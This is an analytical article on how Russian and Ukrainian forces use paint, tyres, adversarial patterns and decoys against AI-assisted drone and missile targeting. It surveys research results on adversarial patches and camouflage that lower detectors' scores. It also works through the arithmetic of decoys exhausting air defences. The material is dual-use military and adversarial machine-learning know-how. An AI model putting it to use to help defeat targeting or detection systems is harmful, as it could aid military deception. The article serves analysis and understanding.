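People targeted by drones that find or follow targets by camera have a reason to change how those targets look. Armies have long hidden vehicles from human eyes, but a trained neural network makes different mistakes from a person and can miss a truck that anyone at the roadside would notice. An opponent can try to cause such a mistake by making the vehicle look unlike the network's training data, or by using a computer to design a pattern that lowers a particular model's score. Russian units have changed the appearance of trucks and bombers with paint and tyres, but nobody has published a measurement of how well this works. Researchers have measured the effects of computed patterns in detail, though mostly in simulation.

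### What the opponent has to know

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that a network learns to associate labels with features such as colours, patterns and textures. For Russian vehicles in Ukraine, forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol are obvious candidates. An opponent can try to disturb these cues by repainting a truck, with only a rough guess at what the training pictures show and without seeing the drone's software. But the opponent can't check whether the new paint works, and it may achieve nothing, because networks sometimes cope with pictures unlike their training data.

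Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use, can make the model less accurate even without an opponent. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested a neural network that finds cars in aerial photographs. They measured its mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100% that is higher when a detector finds more targets with fewer false detections. The network scored 56% on ordinary images and 34% after the researchers added simulated snow, rain, fog and changes of light.

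Computing a pattern takes more knowledge. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern that software has optimised to cause errors in a vision model. The software tries the pattern on many images, checks how strongly the model still responds to the target, and adjusts the pattern to weaken that response. This requires the model itself or a substitute similar enough that a pattern optimised on it also works on the original, an effect researchers call transfer. An army would have to recover the model from a captured drone, or bet that its developers had started from a public one.

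Optimising a camouflage pattern can make it much more effective against a detector. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, compares two versions of a splinter camouflage on the clothes of computer-generated people. Both have the same colours and number of shapes, but the arrangement is random in one and optimised in the other. With the most effective set of colours, the detector's average precision was 0.70 for the random version and 0.26 for the optimised one. The random version looked just as odd, so the difference can't be due only to the camouflage's unusual appearance.

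### Striped trucks on the supply roads

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks covered in bold stripes began to circulate on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks painted in two patterns, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. The white paint covered most of the outside of each truck, including the wheels and tyres.

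Press reports called the stripes on the trucks "dazzle" paint, after a scheme that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Dazzle made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed, which they needed to aim a torpedo, but it didn't hide the ship. The stripes on the trucks are meant to stop software from recognising a truck at all.

A Russian military blogger wrote that the zebra stripes on Russian trucks in Ukraine were an attempt to confuse the Hornet, an American-made attack drone, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 report. The Hornet has a polystyrene body and a reported price of $6,000. Ukraine has used it since spring 2026 against Russian supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. An operator reportedly chooses an object, which AI may have flagged,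 and the drone then dives on it without further steering. The coverage quotes bloggers and outside experts on the purpose of the stripes but no Russian official, so this purpose is a likely inference.

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes a vehicle "out of distribution", meaning that to the classifier it no longer looks like the training images. A person sees through the disguise immediately. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a post from his Radionavigation Lab, calls this weakness "brittleness" and attributes it to the models' reliance on very specific features. Humphreys expects any one paint job to work only briefly. Developers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, and Russian units would then change the pattern. The swirling design may be the first such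 change, or different units may have painted their trucks differently, since photographs of both designs were already circulating by 1 June.

The stripes make a truck much easier for a person to see, so Newdick thinks they are useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to look, even through a drone's camera. He adds that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for defence technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. The paint could still help, because an operator can authorise a strike only on something he or she has noticed. If one operator supervises several drones and relies on software to flag trucks, a truck that the software misses may drive past unnoticed. Once an operator has picked the truck out and the drone has locked on, the stripes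 probably matter much less.

The main objection is that paint doesn't hide heat. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, which detect heat from engines and bodies. If a drone finds trucks mainly by heat, she said, the stripes offer very little protection. She is probably right about drones with good thermal cameras, but it isn't clear from the reports which camera the Hornet's recognition software uses. Nick Reynolds, a land-warfare researcher at RUSI, said it also matters whether the paint itself reduces the truck's thermal signature or comes with separate thermal camouflage.

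No published measurement shows whether striped trucks survive more often than plain ones. One of the Russian bloggers who wrote about the paint thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms, but said that only combat experience would show whether it did. Photographs can't settle the question, because a burnt-out striped truck may have been hit by a drone that a person was flying, and an intact one may never have come near a drone. A useful comparison would need the shares of striped and plain trucks hit on the same roads in the same weeks, counting only trucks that came within a drone's view. Ukraine's drone video might make such a count possible. Brave1 said that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine is continuously adapting, but declined to give specifics.

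### Tyres on bombers

Russia had already tried something similar on aircraft. A satellite image from August 2023 shows tyres laid over the wings and the top of the fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, an air base about 480 kilometres from Ukraine. Tyres later appeared on Tu-160 bombers and Su-34 strike aircraft too.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to confuse image-matching seekers, rather than to give physical protection against small drones, as some observers thought. The timing fits the article's explanation, because Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which use infrared imaging seekers to find their targets at the end of their flight. It had also begun to use a version of its own Neptune missile that reportedly has such a seeker.

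The best-known evidence comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. At a public discussion in September 2024, she gave the tyres as an example of how an opponent can disrupt a model. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The article presents this as confirmation of Russia's purpose. Her remark is good evidence that an informed American official believed the tyres could defeat some models, but she gave no error rate, and in the quoted remarks she cited no intelligence about what Russian commanders intended.

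Other Russian measures make the explanation more convincing. Russia painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2 and repainted some Black Sea Fleet warships, apparently for a similar purpose. A painted outline can't stop a drone's explosive, so at least some of these measures were meant to deceive cameras or the people who study their pictures. The tyres could still have served both purposes.

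Tyres may also work where paint would not. The missiles use infrared seekers, and a layer of rubber warms and cools differently from the metal skin, so it could change the heat image as well as the visible one. Operators can update an image-matching seeker by loading a newer picture with the tyres in it, but a neural network needs new labelled examples and retraining. Moore worried that if this took six months, the opponent could put something else on the wings the next day.

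### Camouflage that a developer can anticipate

The closest thing to a measurement of how an unfamiliar appearance affects the detection of military vehicles comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a neural-network detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on 303 real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which are designed to work against more than one kind of sensor. The detector did substantially worse on these than on uncovered vehicles.

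The researchers next used image-generating models to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs, and retrained the detector. Although the detector never trained on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, its mAP on such vehicles rose by 20.1 percentage points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. For multi-spectral covers it rose by 4.4 points, and only after the researchers had adjusted the image generator with 14 real examples.

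This affects how long a striped truck would stay hidden. A developer could generate the thousands of images that Humphreys mentions without capturing or filming any trucks, even before the opponent had painted anything. The developer would still have to guess the kind of disguise. Foliage and netting are easy guesses, but Newdick points out that nobody knows how hard it would be to prepare for an unlimited number of dazzle patterns.

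The Dutch photographs are mostly close-ups from the ground, in which a person can see the vehicle clearly. Stein and colleagues note that the detector had more trouble telling similar vehicles apart than finding them. A weapon that only has to recognise "an armoured vehicle" might therefore lose less accuracy than this detector did. Accuracy might fall further for a drone looking down from several hundred metres, because branches and nets could hide the vehicle's whole outline.

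### Patterns in simulation, on real cars and against unseen models

The largest effects come from simulation. In *TACO*, Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024) covered a virtual truck with an optimised texture and tested it on YOLOv8, a widely used neural-network detector. The detector's average precision fell to 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it effectively failed to detect the truck. Conditions were close to ideal for the attack because the researchers had full access to the model, the texture covered the vehicle's surface, and virtual paint doesn't fade or get dirty.

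*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the few outdoor tests on full-size vehicles. The researchers put printed patches on the roofs of cars, or printed strips on the ground around them. They filmed the cars from about 40 metres up at a side street and from a drone about 60 metres up at a car park. They had full access to the detector, an older model called YOLOv3, and measured how far the patches reduced its confidence that an object was there.

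At the side street, the printed roof patches cut the score by 66 to 80%. Pasting the same kind of patch into digital images had cut it by 71%, so printing weakened the attack little or not at all there. In the car park, digital patches cut the score by 88%, but printed ones cut it by 79% on a blue car, 49% on a grey one and only 25% on a white one. These cars stood in different light, and with one result per car, we can't tell whether the colour, the light or something else caused the difference.

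Digital tests can misjudge which pattern will work best outdoors. In digital images, the strips on the ground achieved a reduction of 81%, against 71% for the roof patches. Outdoors the strips did worse, and on the white car in sunlight they cut the score by 25%, while the roof patch cut it by more than 70%. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position around the car, so small placement errors and changes of viewpoint weaken their effect, while a roof patch moves with the vehicle.

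A lower score hides a vehicle only if it falls below the program's detection threshold. If a car scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a 71% reduction takes the score to about 0.26 and the program misses the car, but a 25% reduction takes it only to about 0.68 and the program still marks the car.

Woo and Lee's table of outdoor results repeats the 2021 table, with the same values and total number of video frames, so the two papers contain only one outdoor experiment between them. The newer paper does have new digital results, which show how much of an attack's apparent success can come from covering part of the car with anything. An optimised roof patch reduced the detector's mAP from 56% to 6%, but a patch with a random pattern reduced it to 20%. The random patch therefore produced over 70% of the drop in mAP that the optimised patch did. The optimisation looks more important if the measure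 is the detector's confidence, which fell by 73% with the optimised patch and 29% with the random one.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) used this kind of control throughout *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They placed a two-metre decal on the roofs of vehicles in a simulated city, using only colours that a real printer had reproduced. They tested eleven models, some of which label every pixel of an image as vehicle or background, while others draw boxes around objects. They had optimised the decal against only two of these models, SegFormer-B0 and RetinaNet. They counted the vehicles each model found in the clean image but missed once the decal was on, then repeated the count with an ordinary decal of the same size.

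| Model | What it does | Decal optimised against it? | Vehicles lost with optimised decal | Vehicles lost with ordinary decal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Labels pixels | No | 76.8% | 17.3% |
| FCN-R50 | Labels pixels | No | 19.3% | 1.2% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Labels pixels | Yes | 12.7% | 0.1% |
| SegFormer-B2 | Labels pixels | No | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| FCOS | Draws boxes | No | 5.3% | 4.9% |
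| RetinaNet | Draws boxes | Yes | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| YOLOv8n | Draws boxes | No | 4.1% | 3.7% |

The decal did the most harm to a model that the researchers hadn't optimised it against, and almost none to SegFormer-B2, which is closely related to a model they had optimised it against. An opponent who tested a pattern on a substitute model could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate its effect on the real one. The optimised pattern barely affected the detectors that draw boxes around objects, even RetinaNet, to which the researchers had full access. Drone software usually marks possible targets with such boxes.

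The decal sometimes made a vehicle easier to find. The pixel-labelling software had trouble with the blank roof of a simulated box truck, and a plain grey square on that roof improved the software's outline of the truck in 96% of views. A crew without access to the drone's software could alter a truck and unknowingly make it easier to find.

Much of the difference between these weak results and the near-total success of *TACO* seems to come from how much of the vehicle the pattern covers. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* contains a similar contrast for camouflage on people. When the researchers pasted the camouflage on as a rectangular patch, optimising it lowered average precision by at most 0.06. When it covered all of a person's clothes, the drop was 0.32 to 0.43. The test images also differed, so coverage may not explain the whole gap.

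Full coverage also appears to transfer better. The Fraunhofer patterns, which the researchers optimised against one version of YOLOv10, lowered average precision by a mean of 0.37 across YOLO versions 9 to 12, with a range of 0.18 to 0.51, but these detectors all belong to one family. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a drop of at least 47.1% in average precision when vehicle camouflage was tested on detectors other than the one it was made for. The patterns also lowered the detector's confidence in a physical test, but that test used phone photographs of patterns projected onto scale models, which differ considerably from real vehicles in the field.

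Mud could weaken the Fraunhofer patterns, which lost most of their effect when the researchers kept the shapes but changed the set of colours. Fading and dust also change colours, though less drastically. The paper leaves physical tests to later work.

Patterns also work less well at shallow angles and long distances. In the simulated city, the decal hid 28.9% of vehicles from SegFormer-B0 when the camera pointed within 10 degrees of straight down, 7.4% at 30 to 40 degrees, and none beyond 60 degrees. For views from nearly overhead, it hid 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 metres but only 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. If an attack drone approached at a shallow angle and locked on from several hundred metres, a roof decal would appear in its camera image as a sliver a pixel or two wide.

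Painting the whole truck avoids the problem of angle but not distance. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) notes that a camera loses the details of a texture as range increases, so a pattern doesn't necessarily work better on a vehicle that is already hard to see. With the wide-angle camera from the earlier example, 640 pixels across 90 degrees, a Russian stripe 30 centimetres wide fills a single pixel at about 100 metres. At 500 metres each pixel would blend several stripes, and the truck would look pale instead of striped. The unusual colour might still confuse a network, but the pattern would have no effect until the drone came closer. A lens with a narrower field of view would show the stripes from farther away.

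Pictures of a single successful attack are a poor guide to how well a pattern will hide a vehicle in the field. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate pattern for each of 24 images, and every pattern hid its vehicle, even when limited to printable colours. A single printable pattern meant to work on every vehicle and from every position hid 10 of the same 24. The second result is the relevant one for a painted truck, because its crew can't choose when or from what angle a drone will view it.

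The same researchers printed their decal, stuck it on two die-cast toy vehicles and photographed them with and without it. At full scale, 21 of the 24 pairs of photographs corresponded to camera heights used in the simulation, and the decal hid the vehicle in none of them. Its only success came at the closest range, outside the simulated heights. Zero successes in 21 tries rules out a true rate above 13.3% with 95% confidence, so the result is consistent with the 12.1% rate that the researchers report from simulation. That limit assumes the 21 tries were independent, but the photographs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts once, the limit rises to about 35%. The test therefore can't show whether printing ruined the decal.

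### The cost of catching disguised trucks

A drone's developers can counter paint by adding a second sensor, such as a thermal camera, and combining its information with the normal camera's. This is called sensor fusion, and how well it works against paint depends on the rule for combining the two. Suppose the software recognises 20% of striped trucks in the normal image and 70% in the thermal image, and that its errors in the two are independent. If it marks a truck when either image matches, it finds 76% of the trucks. If it requires a match in both, it finds 14%, so the paint still hides most of them.

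Marking a vehicle as a target when either the visible or the thermal image matches defeats the paint but raises more false alarms than requiring both to match. If the software wrongly matches 2% of civilian vehicles in each image, and the errors are independent, the "either" rule marks about 4% of them and the "both" rule 0.04%. Real systems usually combine scores less crudely but face the same trade-off. Heat is also better for distinguishing a running truck from a shed than an army truck from a civilian one, because Ural and KAMAZ also sell trucks to civilians, and their engines are just as warm.

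Another response is to lower the software's threshold for flagging a vehicle as military, but this also flags more civilian vehicles. In an invented example, 20 military and 180 civilian vehicles use a road, and the software flags 18 of the military ones and 2 of the civilian ones. Stripes reduce the number of military vehicles flagged to 8. A lower threshold brings that number back up to 16 but also raises the number of civilian vehicles flagged to 14, so civilian vehicles go from a tenth of all those flagged to nearly half. RFE/RL reports that Ukraine's drones have destroyed trucks on roads used by both military and civilian traffic.

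Retraining is more precise than a lower threshold, but it can make the network confuse civilian vehicles with military ones. De Cubber said that a network trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses. But adding trucks in stripes, swirls and every other colour to the training data teaches the network to generalise by giving paint less weight, and paint is one of the few visible differences between an army KAMAZ and a civilian one. A developer could instead teach the network that stripes mean a hostile vehicle, but Marijan warned that a system trained too hard on one pattern might also react to lookalikes, including logos on civilian vehicles and printed designs on buildings.

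Neither Ukraine nor the outside experts have given a figure for how often targeting software marks civilian vehicles, before or after the stripes appeared, so the added risk is inferred from how classifiers work, not from recorded cases. Developers could limit this risk by letting the drone pursue only high-scoring marks on its own and sending the rest to an operator. An operator would recognise a striped army truck at a glance, but only with a working video link, which Russian jammers are meant to cut.

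## Decoys that exhaust a targeting system

A decoy gives a detector something false to find, whereas disguise makes the detector miss a real vehicle. A decoy can therefore work even if the detector's error rates never change. Anyone who acts on the detections then uses more missiles, time and attention for each real tank they hit.

### How false targets crowd out real ones

Suppose a detector flags 90% of real targets and 60% of decoys. If there are 40 real targets and 10 decoys, it flags 36 real targets and 6 decoys, so 86% of its flags are real. If there are 10 real targets and 40 decoys, it still detects 90% of the real targets, but it flags 9 real targets and 24 decoys, so only 27% of its flags are real.

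In general, let r be the share of real targets that the detector flags, d the share of decoys that it flags, and k the number of decoys per real target. Then:

share of flags that are real = r / (r + k × d)

With k = 0.25 this gives 0.9 / 1.05, or 86%, and with k = 4 it gives 0.9 / 3.3, or 27%. Sheds, wrecks and civilian vehicles would lower both figures further.

The opponent can raise k, the number of decoys per real target, by building more decoys. The developer can change only r, the share of real targets the detector flags, and d, the share of decoys it flags. Raising r barely helps. With four decoys per real target and d at 60%, even a detector that found every real target would have only 29% of its flags on real targets. To get back to 86%, the developer would have to cut d to less than 4% without missing any more real targets.

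Decoys do the most harm when ammunition is short. An air-defence unit with this detector might have 20 missiles that never miss. If 10 armed drones arrive alone, the unit flags and shoots down 9, and one gets through. If 40 decoys arrive with them, the unit flags 33 targets but can shoot down only 20. If it chooses among them at random, it shoots down between five and six armed drones on average, and between four and five get through.

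*The Persistent Effectiveness of Decoys in Land Forces' Operations* (Toroi, 2024) cites a Chinese study in which one decoy per real target cut a unit's losses by up to 40%. Three per real target cut losses by 50% and raised the enemy's consumption by 70%. The invented detector gives similar numbers. With one decoy per real target, 40% of the detector's flags are false, so an enemy with a fixed number of shots wastes 40% of them. With three, the enemy wastes 67%, but if it also fires 70% more shots, the unit's losses fall by only 43%. Toroi doesn't explain how the study reached its figures, so the match may be a coincidence.

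### What each kind of decoy imitates

A visual decoy copies a target's shape and colour. Toroi, who teaches at Romania's national defence university, describes mannequins with fake guns near Kharkiv in 2022, inflatable HIMARS launchers, and copies of the M777 howitzer that each take a Ukrainian factory about two weeks to build. These decoys only have to look right at the distance and resolution at which the opponent sees them.

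An inflatable tank has no engine, so a thermal camera may show it as colder than a tank that has just been driven. Some decoys therefore include a heat source. According to CSIS, the camera on Skydio's X10D reconnaissance drone can help an operator judge whether a vehicle has run recently. That doesn't show whether the vehicle is real, because a real tank that has been parked all night is also cold.

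Radar decoys return a strong echo. Many use a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses incoming radar waves onto a reflective surface, which sends them back toward the radar. The lens can make a small foam drone look like a larger one. Russian forces have also put radar reflectors beside a bridge to draw missiles away from it, and flown balloons with metal shapes hanging from them so that Ukrainian radars would mistake them for missiles or drones. Iskander ballistic missiles also release decoys.

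Radio decoys imitate transmissions, such as the traffic of a command post. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a simple case from January 2025. Édouard Maurin was working in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk, and his unit didn't know whether Ukrainian forces still held a trench. He pretended over the radio to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers come out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person and start checking the trench. Maurin concluded that the Russians held it and had been listening. He later founded Fog Defence, which makes decoys that replicate military signatures, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

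Combining sensors helps most against decoys when every sensor must match, but most against paint when one match is enough. Suppose a dummy fools a normal camera 60% of the time and a thermal camera 30% of the time, independently. Software that marks a target when either image matches accepts 72% of dummies, while software that requires both to match accepts only 18%. But requiring both also lets more painted trucks escape, so no simple rule works against an army that paints its real trucks and also sets out dummies.

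### Gerbera and Parodiya drones

Russia uses very large numbers of decoys in its long-range drone attacks on Ukraine. The Associated Press investigation *Operation False Target* (November 2024) traces the plan to late 2022. A person familiar with Russian drone production said the idea was to launch armed drones together with dozens of decoys that look the same on radar. Most of the armed drones are Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that usually carry 50 kilograms of explosives and fly into their targets. The main decoys are the Gerbera, made of foam, and the Parodiya, made of wood. Both carry a Luneburg lens, according to Maurin.

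These decoys were meant to fool air-defence crews reading radar screens, not neural networks. "For us, it's just a point on the radar," Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, told the Associated Press. The crews could see the point's speed, direction and altitude but not what the drone carried. They couldn't risk letting an armed drone through, so they had to try to stop everything. In the formula, d was close to 100%, and more careful crews couldn't have lowered it with the same radar.

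In late 2024 the factory was making about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day, the same four-to-one ratio as in the example above. But decoys made up only "more than half" of the drones launched, and the Associated Press doesn't explain the gap. Armed drones from stock or other sources may account for it.

The decoys' share of launches has fallen somewhat since then. Figures in Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) imply 42% in September 2025 and 40% in December. The share was about 37% in February 2026, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV* (2026), and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation gives 35% for April. These figures agree partly because they draw on the Ukrainian air force's approximate counts. Anokhin's table also lists armed drones for January to August 2025, but those numbers assume a constant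 59% share, so they can't show whether the mix changed in those months.

There is no reliable percentage for the most recent months. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), an anonymous analyst's monthly count, describes the number of decoys in November 2026 as unknown but "highly likely" low. Russia was still using both types at the start of that month, according to the air force's report on a 433-drone attack, relayed in NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026).

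### Do the decoys help armed drones get through?

In every month of Anokhin's table, the number of hits equals launches minus interceptions, so any drone that Ukraine didn't stop counts as a hit, even a decoy that flew on until it ran out of fuel. Dividing hits by the number of armed drones can therefore overstate how often armed drones get through. In December 2025, Russia launched 5,131 drones, of which 3,065 were armed, and Anokhin counts 886 hits. This is 17% of all the drones or 29% of the armed ones. If decoys and armed drones escaped at the same rate, the correct figure for armed drones would also be 17%.

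The comparison between large and small attacks is also hard to interpret. The largest attacks usually have a higher share of decoys but the lowest hit rates. On the night of 26 December, Russia launched 519 drones, 300 of them armed, and 25 got through. In some attacks with 100 to 200 drones, 40 to 50% got through. This doesn't show that decoys are useless. Anokhin points out that armed drones do better near the front line and the border, where flights are short, while some of the large attacks with low hit rates went deep into Ukraine.

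The decoys may also serve mainly to help other weapons. Anokhin argues that the most important purpose of the drones in a large combined attack is to exhaust air defences before the much more expensive missiles arrive. One could test this by comparing how many missiles got through to similar targets on nights with many decoys and on nights with few. Drone hit rates can't be used to test it, because on this account a decoy succeeds when it is shot down.

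Even if Ukrainian crews could recognise every Gerbera, ignoring them would be risky. Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* reports Ihnat's warning that decoys can carry explosives. Others carry cameras or reconnaissance equipment that helps Russia locate air defences and radars. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) relays a Ukrainian intelligence analysis of the Gerbera-2, an enlarged version with a 25-kilogram warhead, a 1,200-kilometre range and a rear-facing camera for spotting interceptor drones. Software that has learned to ignore anything resembling a Gerbera might now let a warhead through.

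### What it costs to shoot at everything

A Gerbera costs $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed $50,000 to $70,000, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026). Maurin says a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars, while the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, costs $2,500. A missile that shoots down a Gerbera therefore costs at least a hundred times as much as its target, while a Sting costs about the same.

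Suppose Russia launches 60 Shaheds at $50,000 each and 40 Gerberas at $2,500 each. The attack costs $3.1 million. The table shows what Ukraine would spend if every interceptor hit, with the missile priced at $500,000.

| Interceptor | Shooting at all 100 drones | Shooting at the 60 Shaheds only | Saved by recognising decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million |
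| Sting | $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |

Cheap interceptors reduce the damage that decoys do, but they don't make decoys easier to recognise. Even if half the Stings missed and Ukraine needed an average of two for each drone, shooting at everything would cost $500,000, about a sixth of what the attack cost. Ukraine could still run out of crews and time. The missile row overstates what Ukraine has spent, because its forces stop many drones with jamming or cheaper weapons. An expensive missile may still be worth firing if the drone would otherwise hit a power station.

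Faster drones weaken this defence. Militarnyi's *Russia Has Quintupled Use of Jet-Powered Drones Against Ukraine* (2026) quotes Ihnat as saying that some of the new jet-powered drones reach about 600 kilometres an hour, while Ukrainian interceptor drones reach about 300. He says Russia moved to jets because of Ukraine's success against Shaheds. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, reports that the interception rate for long-range drones fell from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July, mainly because of faster models. The share that got through therefore rose by a third, from 9.9% to 13.2%.

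If defenders need expensive missiles against jet-powered drones, a decoy that could pass for one would be very valuable. The existing foam and wooden decoys probably can't, because radar measures speed and they fly much too slowly. Jet-powered drones made up 44% of the drones that Owl Insight counted in November's night attacks. As that share grows, defenders can identify more of the armed drones by speed alone, which might give Russia one reason to use fewer of the old decoys.

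Ukraine also sends decoys into Russia. Maurin names the Spectr, a long-range model that OM Defence System makes to exhaust Russian air defences, but gives no figures for its use or results. Russia's defence ministry says it destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, but Owl Insight considers the ministry's figures heavily manipulated. Even an accurate total would be hard to interpret without knowing how many of the drones were decoys, because every decoy shot down would make Russia's air defences look more successful.

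### Mock aircraft and false Patriot batteries

In January 2026 a BM-35 drone from Rubicon, the Russian drone unit mentioned earlier, flew about 200 kilometres behind the front line and struck what looked like an F-16 fighter at an air base near Kropyvnytskyi in central Ukraine. The video showed drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape, and Rubicon conceded that the aircraft was fake, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16*. The BM-35 is an FPV drone, so a person almost certainly chose the target. The strike shows that the mock-up could fool a human over a video link long enough to draw an attack, but it doesn't show how recognition software would have classified it.

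People also choose the target in the best-described use of Patriot decoys. Two American air-defence officers, Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, open an article for West Point's Modern War Institute with an undated account of it. Russian analysts identify a Patriot battery from drone video, a drone crew picks out its radar, and a strike team destroys it. Russian bloggers then notice wooden interceptor missiles and a crew member calmly driving a tow truck up to the wreck. The account shows how such a deception works, though it may be an illustration rather than a report of a particular strike.

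The officers explain that the copies don't have to be perfect because jamming and the threat of being shot down have pushed both armies towards cheap reconnaissance drones with low-resolution video. A decoy of painted wood and scrap parts can look real from above. Ukrainian teams also move the false radar and launchers around as a real crew would, and tend to them after a strike. Real Patriot units limit their radar emissions, which makes a silent decoy more plausible. Even if the Russians eventually discover the trick, they have lost time in which the real battery could fire or move.

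Alexander and Burlison cite Russian claims as evidence that the decoys work. Russian officials said by May 2025 that they had destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and later that year they claimed as many as five more. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using them. The claims are clearly too high, but decoys are only one possible reason. Officials may have exaggerated for propaganda, or counted a damaged radar or launcher as a whole system. The same explanations could account for Russia's claim, at one point, to have destroyed more HIMARS launchers than Ukraine had received.

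Strikes on identified decoys are better evidence. Toroi cites a video of an Iskander missile, which costs about €3 million, hitting an inflatable HIMARS. He also reports that Russian forces have destroyed more than half of the decoys that the Ukrainian company Metinvest delivered to the army. This suggests that Russian forces often mistook them for real equipment, but it doesn't show how much real equipment survived as a result. The value of losing a decoy also depends on which weapon destroyed it. Ukraine benefits greatly when Russia uses an Iskander on an inflatable, but may not benefit when a cheap drone destroys a decoy that took two weeks to build.

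Decoys were a problem for armies long before drones. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks and guns, and people still disagreed after the war about how many real ones NATO had destroyed.

Recognising a decoy can itself be dangerous. According to Toroi, Russian forces put inflatable weapons where Ukrainians would find them, waited a few days and then replaced them with real ones to ambush Ukrainian troops. The trick worked well at first, and even after Ukraine discovered it, the inflatables made Ukrainian forces hesitate. A database that recorded the position as "decoy" and stopped checking it would miss the switch, while a classifier that processed each new image independently might detect it.

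### Can AI see through a decoy?

The CSIS study that credits AI with countering decoys gives the plausible reason that recognition software doesn't get tired and may detect small differences that people miss. But the study also lists decoys among the main obstacles for ATR. Both claims could be true of different decoys, since software might reject an inflatable that it has processed many times and accept a new one. The study doesn't report the share of decoys that any system mistakes for real targets.

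Maurin, writing in October 2026, is more cautious. He thinks decoys should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, as well as the enemy commander. But he says their effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". This admission is more credible because he founded a decoy company and it goes against his interest. He also accepts that software trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known false signature, so a new decoy may work only the first time an opponent encounters it.

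How soon that advantage ends depends partly on how easily the opponent can collect labelled examples. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, uses machine learning to identify aircraft by sound. According to CSIS, when a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough examples to train the software, and then updates every station remotely. CSIS doesn't say whether Zvook can tell a Gerbera from a Shahed. Russia launches so many drones that Ukraine can gather recordings and wreckage quickly. Decoys on the ground are harder to learn from because there are fewer of them, and the attacker may never find out which of its targets were false.

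Maurin also argues that even a decoy that doesn't fool the software uses up analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity. The point about attention is stronger, because a program that already examines 30 video frames a second can usually handle a few more objects, while a person who has to check 33 flags instead of 9 has much more work. If a weapon attacks without such a check, the attacker loses almost nothing when the software rejects a decoy but loses the weapon when it accepts one.

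Better recognition can't filter out every decoy, because some decoys are real equipment. The United States has given Ukraine old F-16s that can't fly, for training, and Euromaidan Press notes that they could also serve as decoys. Software that labelled one "F-16" would be right. To avoid wasting a drone on it, the attacker would need to know that the aircraft never takes off, which a single picture can't show.

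## How fast each side answers the other

Decoys, paint and jammers tend to work best before the other side understands them. In the countermeasure cycle, one side introduces a new system, the opponent counters it, the first side responds, and the sequence repeats. Officers and analysts have given estimates of the cycle's length ranging from two days to seven months, partly because they are timing different things.

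### From first sighting to a working answer

An army can't counter a new weapon until someone notices that it is new. Engineers then have to find out what the weapon relies on and how to interfere with it, and the army has to get the countermeasure to the units under attack. Any of these steps can take most of the total time.

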